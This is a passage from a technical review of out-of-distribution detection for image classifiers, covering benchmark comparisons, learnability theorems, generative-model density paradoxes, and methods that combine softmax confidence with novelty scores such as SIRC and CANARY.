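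All the detectors performed close to chance. The best compared the direction of an input's features with that of its nearest training example and had an average AUROC of 0.531. Other checks on the features did slightly worse, averaging 0.520 for a normalizing flow, 0.513 for a Mahalanobis check and 0.512 for nearest-neighbor distance. Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers on labeled examples of familiar and novel materials. These separated the two groups almost perfectly in a few settings but averaged only 0.543. So in most settings the features contained little information that a simple classifier could use to detect the novelty, and a better distance formula would probably not have helped.

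The networks' average error was larger on the novel materials in only 153 of the 264 settings, so failing to detect novelty was not always harmful. In those 153 settings, distance and density checks tended to work better when the error increased more. Training a network to predict numbers also does not encourage it to group its features by class, which may make these checks less effective than they are in image classification.

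Checks that use features can also react to irrelevant changes. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known ImageNet classes to the familiar test images. When the novel images resembled the training classes, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, it fell from 0.738 to 0.612. The AUROC of maximum softmax fell further, from 0.760 to 0.608.

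Zhang and colleagues consider this a defect, because a person would still recognize a blurred dog as a dog. But the network's accuracy was 54% on the enlarged test set, compared with 76% on the original images, so rejecting the altered images would often have prevented an error. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical systems may need to detect such changes. Hospitals often have too little data to train a network that works with every scanner, so an alarm about an unfamiliar scanner can be more useful than trying to generalize.

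An engineer can combine a check on the raw input with one on the features and flag the input if either score is high. Each check can catch some novel inputs that the other misses, but combining them also produces more false alarms. If each check independently flags 5% of familiar inputs, together they flag 9.75%.

### Early tests in automotive research

A car needs a fallback when its cameras record something unfamiliar, so car makers have a practical reason to compare novelty detectors. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed a common set of tests for "supervisors", their term for runtime monitors. When a supervisor detects novelty, it should hand control to a "safe track" of conventional software without machine learning. Their six test cases ranged from handwritten characters to real driving videos, in which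 dry daylight counted as familiar and rain or darkness as novel.

The tests were demonstrated with a softmax supervisor and an autoencoder. The softmax supervisor had an AUROC of 0.857 at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network still misclassified some of the images with the lowest novelty scores, so even the strictest threshold could not remove every error.

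In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) later compared three supervisors (maximum softmax, ODIN and OpenMax) on four types of network. OpenMax adjusts the softmax probabilities according to an input's distance from the training data. They repeated the tests after every tenth pass through the training set. Versions of a network whose accuracies differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point could differ in AUROC by as much as 0.10 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.20 on house numbers. An engineer would therefore have to retest the supervisor after each retraining, even if accuracy has not changed.

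On one network, VGG16, all three supervisors tended to rate random noise as more familiar than real photographs. The AUROC was 0.33 for maximum softmax and about 0.06 for the other two, far below the 0.5 of a random score. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to the noise producing stronger activations than the training images did. All three supervisors rely at least partly on the network's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a check on the raw input would have caught the noise.

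### Does any kind of check win consistently?

The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near novelty, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 network, from far novelty, such as house numbers, which also differ in style. Zhang and colleagues extended it to ImageNet and to about 40 methods. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it was hard to say which novel images were similar to them, so the team grouped the ImageNet novelty sets by their difficulty for existing detectors, which makes the far sets easier by definition.

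The table gives the AUROC of several methods applied to ordinary residual networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
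| Nearest neighbor | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

ASH simplifies the features and then computes an energy score from the resulting logits, so it is a native uncertainty estimate. It was the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbor distance was the best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than maximum softmax on the near ImageNet sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best on every benchmark. Results also depend on the type of network. ASH lost much of its advantage on transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better on transformers than on residual networks.

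Feature-based checks did better in a more recent comparison with stronger classifiers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on the most accurate of its eight ImageNet classifiers, using 15 partly overlapping sets of novel images. A Mahalanobis check had the lowest FPR@95 on eight sets, and other scores that use features had the lowest on six. On the remaining set, the best score used only logits, computed after limiting extreme activations. Detectors that use feature distances or similar measures did best on 14 of the 15 sets, well above their share of the detectors tested (12 of 21).

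Choosing the best detector for each set also makes the results look better than a deployed system could achieve. Even so, the lowest FPR@95 ranged from 1.2% for pictures of plants to 65.0% for Fi-ImageNet-1k, the new set that Rozumnyi and colleagues created.

This set consists of 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's test collection. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". Human annotators confirmed that none showed an object from the 1,000 classes. Because the images come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in style. Across all eight classifiers, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of them. Mahalanobis checks were best for six of the classifiers, though often by only a few percentage points.

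Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, which can compare an image with the names of classes outside the training set as well as the known ones. For one such model, a list of similar class names generated by a language model reduced the FPR@95 from 71.8% to 51.3%. With the true names of the novel objects, it fell to 6.0%. A real system would not have those names, but the result shows that the model's features contained enough information to recognize most of the novel images, so a better check could make a large difference here, unlike in many of the materials tests.

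Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 add-on novelty checks on 14 medical datasets covering tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. They found that rankings from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images, so choosing a method by those rankings would probably give poor results.

*SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to choose detectors on a limited budget, points out that researchers often assume a detector will perform as well in deployment as it did on benchmarks. It may not, partly because designers sometimes use novel images to tune the detector. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested how much this tuning inflates the results. They trained a simple classifier on a network's features to separate familiar images from those in a novel dataset, then tested it on new images from that dataset and on images from a novel dataset it had never seen.

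| Familiar data | AUROC, same novel dataset | AUROC, unseen novel dataset | AUROC without tuning on novel data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

Most of the tuned detector's apparent gain came from recognizing a particular dataset. For CIFAR-100, it did worse on unseen datasets than a Mahalanobis-type score that used no novel images. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results. When the tuning is more flexible, engineers can estimate performance more realistically by testing the detector on entire datasets left out of tuning.

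## Can a novelty check recognise every kind of unfamiliar input?

None of the detectors compared so far was best on every benchmark. Researchers can't determine whether any detector could be without defining "out-of-distribution", and there is no agreed mathematical definition. D'Angelo and Henning point out that without one, nobody can derive detection guarantees from assumptions an engineer could verify. Each detector uses its own definition. A Mahalanobis check treats an input as novel if its features lie far from every class mean, while the maximum-softmax baseline treats it as novel if the network is unsure of the label.

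An unfamiliar input is informally defined as one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition describes a source of inputs, but a novelty check has to judge inputs one at a time. If hairless cats make up one in ten thousand training photographs, a new picture of one is in-distribution, although its density is low. The distribution can also change while every input stays familiar, as when a camera that used to record many breeds records only tabbies.

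The definition also depends on how much detail matters. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, each dog breed accounts for 0.05% of the data and each cat breed for 5%. A model that captures these frequencies assigns any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. To detect other animals, the designer would want a model that distinguishes only "dog" and "cat" and gives each a probability of 50%. The training data do not specify which differences to ignore, so the user has to decide.

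*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel distributions are relevant. Any given check does worse than chance, for example, if the novel inputs come from the half of the familiar inputs that it rates as least novel. A novel input then outranks a familiar one only if the familiar one is also from that half, and then only half the time, so the AUROC is 0.25. The camera that records only tabbies could be an example.

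### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what a learner can achieve when it sees only familiar examples. At test time it must label the familiar inputs correctly and flag the novel ones. Its total error is

error = (1 − α) × error on familiar inputs + α × error on novel inputs

where α is the share of novel inputs, which the learner doesn't know. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest error that any rule available to it could achieve. This must happen for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration, and at a rate that does not depend on the pair. Ordinary classification can meet this standard without any restriction on the distributions, as long as the set of available rules is not too rich.

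A novelty check cannot recognise every unfamiliar input, because familiar and novel inputs may overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, with familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and novel ones between 1 and 3. If 10% of inputs are novel, the best rule accepts everything up to 2, and its error is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If 90% are novel, the best rule rejects everything above 1, and its error is again 5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner has to use one rule for both. Accepting the overlap gives an error of 45% in the second case, rejecting it gives 45% in the first, and rejecting half of it gives 25% in both. More training examples do not help, because they contain no information about the proportion of inputs that are novel.

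Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for every α:

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on novel inputs

In the example, a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on novel inputs, so the right side is zero. The left side is 5% when α is 0.1. The condition requires a single rule that is best for both groups, and overlap prevents this.

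Even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection may not be learnable, because any finite training set leaves gaps. If a sensor's training readings are 18, 19, 21 and 22, a new reading of 20 could belong to the familiar range or to a narrow band of novel readings inside it. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in this setting if each input is flagged by at least one available rule, there is no limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept, and the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, and neural networks with the usual activation functions generally have one.

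Ranking inputs by novelty does not avoid the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar results for the AUROC, which measures ranking and depends on neither a threshold nor the share of novel inputs.

### Which restrictions make detection learnable

A sufficiently large network can learn to detect novelty if familiar and novel inputs do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this result helps little in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. The theorem guarantees success as the training set grows without limit, but no training set will cover a noticeable fraction of those images.

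Detection is also learnable when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, the inputs are bounded, and a "compatibility" condition holds. Compatibility means that, for each familiar distribution, the network can represent one rule that is nearly the best possible on the familiar data and on every novel distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The overlap example fails it because no rule is nearly best on both groups.

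A more practical restriction is a minimum distance τ between familiar and novel inputs. If τ is 1, every novel input is more than 1 unit from every training example. With enough training examples, almost every familiar input is within 1 unit of one. A nearest-neighbor check with a threshold of 1 therefore misses no novel inputs, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues use this to explain why checks succeed on "far" novelty, such as handwritten digits given to a CIFAR-10 network. "Near" novelty may overlap with familiar inputs, and they leave open when a check can detect it.

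Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition. Fang and colleagues require one training-set size that is enough for every pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider learners that keep requesting examples until they have enough, even if the number differs from case to case. Their main results are:

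| Assumptions | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with one fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Minimum distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and either the familiar or the novel density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No |

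The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Many natural quantities have smooth densities, so the other rows suggest why detectors often work despite the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri add that benchmarks may test average cases, whereas the theorems concern worst cases.

These assumptions are hard to verify because a minimum distance or a lack of overlap depends on novel inputs that the designer has not seen. They must also hold for whatever data the check uses. If feature collapse gives dogs and cats the same features, the distance between them is zero, and theorems that assume a gap do not apply to a check on those features.

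### What a classifier's features leave out

Feature collapse happens because training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its known classes from unknown ones, but engineers also discard some information deliberately. They design convolutional networks to respond in much the same way when an object moves within the picture, and they often train networks on altered images so that predictions stay the same under those alterations. Li and colleagues point out that this makes the predictions a poor signal of covariate shift. For example, if a network handled fog perfectly, its predictions would not show whether an image was foggy.

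Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on the features of both familiar and novel images. They compared it with practical checks on four ImageNet networks (two residual networks and two vision transformers) and three novel datasets (ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist). Even the oracle could not fully separate familiar from novel features on the difficult datasets.

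A Mahalanobis check did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because it gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the novelty. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on familiar inputs. Novel inputs differ only in the first feature, whose mean is 4. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all 100 squared features, so it averages 100 for familiar inputs and 116 for novel ones. Its standard deviation among familiar inputs is about 14, so the AUROC is only about 0.77, whereas a check that used the first feature alone would reach 0.995.

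Li and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only the directions in feature space most useful for a particular novel dataset. They found candidate directions by running principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which data vary most, on familiar and novel features together. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis check rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

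An engineer cannot choose the useful directions in advance, because they differ from one novel dataset to another. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data. It improved detection of ImageNet-OOD for the residual networks, but little or not at all for the transformers.

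Combining features with outputs did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax score. For some networks, the sum worked better on textures than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on the other two datasets. This is consistent with feature collapse, which affects both scores.

Larger networks keep more of the relevant information, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, and even with the largest, the DINOv2 model, the best practical detector performed much worse than the oracle on ImageNet-OOD. Selecting the most useful directions closed much of the gap.

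### Why density is not enough

A generative model of the raw inputs does not depend on a classifier's features. But even a perfect model of p(x) leaves out half of the comparison. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is novel:

odds after seeing x = [p(x|OOD) / p(x)] × odds before seeing x

Here p(x|OOD) is the density of novel inputs. Li and colleagues argue that the ratio in brackets is the right novelty score and that p(x) alone does not determine it.

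In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and novel inputs follow N(2,1). The ratio works out as

p(x|OOD) / p(x) = e^(2x − 2)

Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and novel inputs follow N(2,1). The ratio of the novel density to the familiar density increases with x, so the best check flags large values of x. A check based on the familiar density alone flags values far from 0 in either direction. It rates 2 and −2 as equally novel because both have a density of about 0.054, but the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, about 3,000 times smaller. Ranking inputs by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for ranking by the true familiar density.

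Now suppose the designer models the familiar data as N(μ,1). The most accurate choice is μ = 0, but the AUROC improves as μ moves toward minus infinity. With μ = −3, the model fits the familiar data badly, yet its density falls as x increases over nearly the whole relevant range. It therefore ranks inputs almost exactly as the ratio does, and its AUROC is 0.92.

A designer might still prefer the accurate model, because if the novel inputs followed N(−2,1) instead, the model with μ = −3 would have an AUROC of only 0.08, while the accurate one would still have 0.86. Density is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows where novel inputs will appear. It is the best possible score if they are equally likely everywhere in a limited range, because p(x|OOD) is then constant and the ratio depends only on p(x).

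Another objection is that density depends on how the input is recorded. Suppose a sensor reading x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1. If an engineer records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y). The reading x = 0.1 now has a density of 5 and x = 0.9 has a density of 0.56, although the physical states are the same. The ratio does not change, because the conversion multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

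### How novel images came to look likely

Researchers once expected generative models to avoid the overconfidence of classifiers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

| Training data | Familiar test images | Novel images |
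|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases the novel images received the higher density. For the CIFAR-10 model, the difference was about 1.08 bits in each of 3,072 dimensions, or about 3,300 bits in total, so a typical image of a house number gets a density roughly 2^3,300 times that of a typical familiar photograph. A check that flagged low densities would reject the familiar photographs first. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

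Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Neither averaging five flows nor stopping the training early removed it. The flows gave the highest density to images of a single color.

Their explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but pixels vary less in the house numbers. Near the average, the log density curves downward like the top of a hill, so images that stay closer to it score higher. For two distributions with the same mean, the approximate difference in average log density is

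difference ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of novel inputs − variance of familiar inputs)

The log density has negative curvature, so novel inputs with the same mean as familiar ones but a smaller variance have a higher average log density. If a model N(0,1) fits its training data exactly and the novel inputs have mean 0 and variance 0.25, the curvature is −1 and the difference in average log density is ½ × 0.75, or 0.375. Over 3,072 independent dimensions the difference is 1,152, while the log density of familiar inputs has a standard deviation of only about 39. Almost every novel input would then have a higher density than almost every familiar one.

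Nalisnick and colleagues applied the formula to a simplified flow that stretches space equally for all inputs. The formula predicts that such a flow will assign a higher density to house numbers whatever its weights. They describe the approximation as crude, but it also correctly predicted that making images grayer, which reduces the variance, would raise their density.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows rely mostly on correlations between neighboring pixels, which are similar in all kinds of images, rather than on what the image shows. Training a flow on photographs can therefore raise the density it assigns to any image with smooth regions and edges. Detection improved when they changed the architecture to favor the content of the image.

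Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) questioned whether high density should count as familiar. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* starts from the observation that a model's density may be highest outside its typical set, the region where nearly all of its samples fall. In 3,072 dimensions, samples from a standard normal distribution almost always lie about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the center. The density is highest at the center, but samples essentially never occur there. A typicality check would flag an input at the center, whereas a density check would rate it as the most familiar input possible.

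Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The center is highly unusual if a check measures the length of the input, but it looks normal if the check measures the average of the 3,072 numbers, which is close to 0 for most samples. The designer has to decide which measurement matters, and this is the same problem as deciding which differences make an input novel.

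Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the paradox to errors in the estimated density. If CIFAR-10's true distribution never produces house numbers, a perfect model would assign them zero density and reject them all. The paradox would then not show that density is the wrong quantity to check in this case.

However, better models of familiar data have not reliably solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data. As the models fitted the celebrities better, the AUROC rose and then fell. They also deliberately made the covariance less accurate in the feature model behind the Mahalanobis check, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the fit got worse. A diffusion transformer, a more modern kind of image generator, did reasonably well on iNaturalist images after training on ImageNet but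 failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

These experiments do not refute the estimation account, because a model's score on familiar test data measures how well it estimates density where data exist, while detection depends on its estimates elsewhere. But the experiments do mean that an engineer cannot choose a generative model for novelty detection by how well it fits familiar data.

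### Worst cases and foreseeable cases

The impossibility results show that every check fails on some kind of novelty, but they don't show that a deployed system will encounter that kind. Fang and colleagues conclude from their theorems that engineers should design different detectors for different situations instead of looking for a universal one.

An engineer can often foresee some novelties. For the cat and dog classifier, these might include night photographs, photographs taken through a dirty lens and blank frames from a failed camera. The engineer can collect examples of each and measure how many a check catches. A flow could rate a blank frame as extremely familiar, but a simple rule that flags images with almost no contrast would catch it. The engineer can also use the examples to estimate p(x|OOD), the missing half of the ratio, but the estimate covers only novelties like those examples,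 as Li and colleagues found when they trained a network with an extra "none of these" class.

Broad pretraining helps a network detect kinds of novelty that nobody listed in advance. Li and colleagues recommend it, despite their criticism of the whole approach, because a network that has learned about many kinds of objects has more features that can separate new classes from known ones. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR@95 of 80% with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 model. On textures, the FPR@95 fell from 54% to 34%. Part of the gain may come from pretraining images that resemble the supposedly novel ones. Such overlap would make the benchmark less informative about truly new objects, but it would still help a deployed system if the objects it encounters are missing only from its list of labels.

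## Do novelty checks catch wrong predictions better than confidence does?

Novelty and error are different targets, because a network can be wrong about a familiar input and right about a novel one. Together, the two distinctions give four cases:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A cat in daylight, labeled "cat" | A small, furry dog in daylight, labeled "cat" |
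| Novel input | A cat at night, labeled "cat" | An airplane, labeled "cat" |

A perfect novelty check rejects the bottom row, while a perfect error detector rejects the right-hand column. The novelty check accepts the wrong answer about the furry dog because the input is familiar, which is a safety problem. It also rejects the correct answer about the cat at night, which reduces availability, or how readily the system delivers correct service. Confidence doesn't match either a row or a column. It tends to be low for ambiguous inputs, so it can catch the error about the dog, but it misses any error the network makes with high confidence.

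Recall is the share of wrong predictions that a monitor rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that were wrong predictions. In the earlier example of daylight and night photographs, a perfect novelty check rejects 20 of the 25 wrong predictions, so its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 20%. If airplanes replace the night photographs, its recall is 95% and its precision is 100%.

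### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge runtime monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. One of their reasons is that any line between familiar and novel inputs is arbitrary, whereas each prediction is either right or wrong. For example, as they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, with no exact point at which the brightness became novel. They acknowledge that extreme distortion also makes the correct label doubtful, because a person may no longer be able to recognize what the picture shows.

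To measure how much the choice of target matters, they trained monitors on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. With two networks per dataset, this gave 54 test settings.

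They first simulated a perfect novelty check by using the true labels for "familiar" and "novel". Even on new classes, its median recall was below 93%, so in most of these settings it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was even lower for distorted images and attacks. Precision was 100% on new classes, where every prediction is wrong, but much lower on the other two types because the network still classified many of those images correctly.

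The 7% figure depends on the mix of images. If a test has equal numbers of familiar images and images from new classes, and the network classifies 93% of the familiar ones correctly, it makes 7 errors on familiar images for every 100 on novel ones, because it misclassifies every image from a new class. A perfect novelty check then catches 100 of every 107 errors, or 93%. If only one image in a thousand is novel, there are about 70 errors on familiar images for each error on a novel one, and the same check misses almost 99% of all errors.

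Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, maximum softmax, the energy score, and versions of the last two with ReAct, which limits extreme activations. The monitors ranked differently for detecting errors than for detecting novelty. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty, and ReAct's benefit was more apparent for errors. An engineer who chose a monitor from novelty results could therefore overlook the one that catches the most errors.

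The choice of target also affects how to build a monitor. A misclassified training image is familiar, so a novelty check should accept it, but an error detector should not treat it as a safe example. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting a simplified box monitor, average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and average precision stayed at 0.68. Henzinger and colleagues had already left these images out when building their boxes.

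### Confidence and novelty scores compared

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared confidence scores and novelty detectors on six image datasets. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage (the fraction of predictions accepted). Suppose a network makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong prediction has the lowest score, it is accepted last, so the error rates as coverage grows are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 6%. If it has the highest score, it is accepted first, so the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 52%.

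The table gives the AURC for a vision transformer in the CIFAR-100 tests. For the second row, the labels were broad groups, and one member of each group was missing from training.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen members of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Distorted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
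| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis check did better than maximum softmax only on two of the three sets of new classes. It did worse on every familiar test set and under every covariate shift across all six datasets. The new-class tests favor novelty checks, because Jaeger and colleagues removed familiar images that the network had misclassified. They conclude that no published method they tested beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures.

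Rounding can hide the advantage of softmax confidence. Logit gaps of 20 and 30 give confidences about two billionths and one ten-trillionth below 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, so a monitor can't rank them. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.86 in 32-bit. Some comparisons may therefore have understated how well confidence detects wrong predictions.

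Newer detectors have not changed the result for familiar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores under the same test protocol. Scores based on the predicted probabilities were again the best at identifying misclassified familiar images, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

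The best score for detecting novel images depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training data. With the convolutional network, the energy score and maximum logit did best on images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on distant ones. With the transformer, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of variation in the training features could reconstruct a new input's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a useful shortlist of detectors from how a network's training features cluster, without any novel images. The prediction worked well only between closely related convolutional networks, so it isn't yet a general way to choose a detector.

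### Why better novelty detection can mean worse error detection

Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs assigns a confidence of 0.99 to a correctly labeled cat, 0.60 to a dog it mislabels as a cat, and 0.70 to an airplane. Ranking the airplane above the dog is a mistake for novelty detection, because only the airplane is unfamiliar. The order doesn't matter for error detection, because the system should reject both. A new score can therefore improve novelty detection by raising the dog's score toward the cat's, which makes the error harder to catch.

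Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that this happens in practice. They trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of novel images. The table shows the share of wrong predictions and the share of novel images that each score accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of correctly classified familiar images. The residual is the size of the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. ViM combines the residual with the energy score, and SIRC is Xia and Bouganis's proposed method.

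| Score | Familiar errors accepted | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy score | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| Residual | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, softmax and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

The energy score caught more novel images than maximum softmax but missed many more errors on familiar images. It is computed from the network's outputs, so the trade-off affects the network's own uncertainty estimates as well as explicit novelty checks. The residual, an explicit check, did no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images. Training fits the softmax probabilities to the correct labels of familiar images, which makes them useful for finding errors on those images. Scores that depart from these probabilities lose some of this information.

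### Combining the two signals

SIRC stands for softmax information retaining combination. It keeps confidence as the main score and uses a novelty check to increase suspicion when the features look unusual. With the residual as the check, it works as follows:

1. Compute the softmax confidence.
2. Compute a familiarity score S, the negative of the residual, so that novel inputs tend to have lower values.
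3. Measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S on familiar data, and set a = μ − 3σ.
4. Compute suspicion = (1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−(S − a)/σ)).
5. Reject the input if its suspicion is above a threshold.

The second factor is close to 1 for a typical familiar input and grows quickly once S is more than three standard deviations below the mean. Three invented inputs illustrate the effect:

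| Input | Confidence | S, in standard deviations from the mean | Second factor | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous cat | 0.60 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Airplane | 0.95 | −6 | 21.1 | 1.05 |

Confidence alone would reject the ambiguous cat first and might accept the airplane. SIRC rejects the airplane first and leaves the order of the two cats unchanged.

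The second factor never falls below 1, so a misleading novelty check does little harm. On colonoscopy images, the residual was worse than chance. ViM accepted 45% of these images, compared with 14% for the energy score alone. SIRC with entropy accepted 18.1%, barely more than the 17.5% for entropy alone. But multiplying the factors means that a confidence of exactly 1 gives a suspicion of zero, however strange the features are. The rounding errors that Jaeger and colleagues describe could therefore disable the novelty check on the most confident predictions.

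Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, investigated which information in the features adds something to confidence. Used alone, checks that compare an input with its predicted class outperformed checks that compare it with the whole training set by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. Combining each kind with confidence shrank the advantage to about 0.2 points. The class comparison mostly measures how well the input fits one class rather than another, which confidence already reflects.

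Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance from a new input to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class. It then converts both signals to percentiles and combines them:

trust = w · ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(typicality percentile)

The percentiles come from correctly classified validation images. A typicality percentile of 0.01 means only 1% of those images were farther from their neighbors. If w is 0.8, an input with a confidence percentile of 0.6 and a typicality percentile of 0.01 gets a trust score of −1.33, while one with percentiles of 0.4 and 0.5 gets −0.87. The second input ranks as more trustworthy even though the network is less confident about it.

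Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks in 385 combinations of network and shift. CANARY did at least as well as maximum softmax in 382 of them. The largest gains came on natural changes, such as unusual photographs and artistic versions of known objects, but many gains were small. AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for one version of a transformer and by 0.08 for another version whose confidence was more reliable to begin with. The tests covered known classes under covariate shift, so they don't show how well CANARY handles objects with no correct label.

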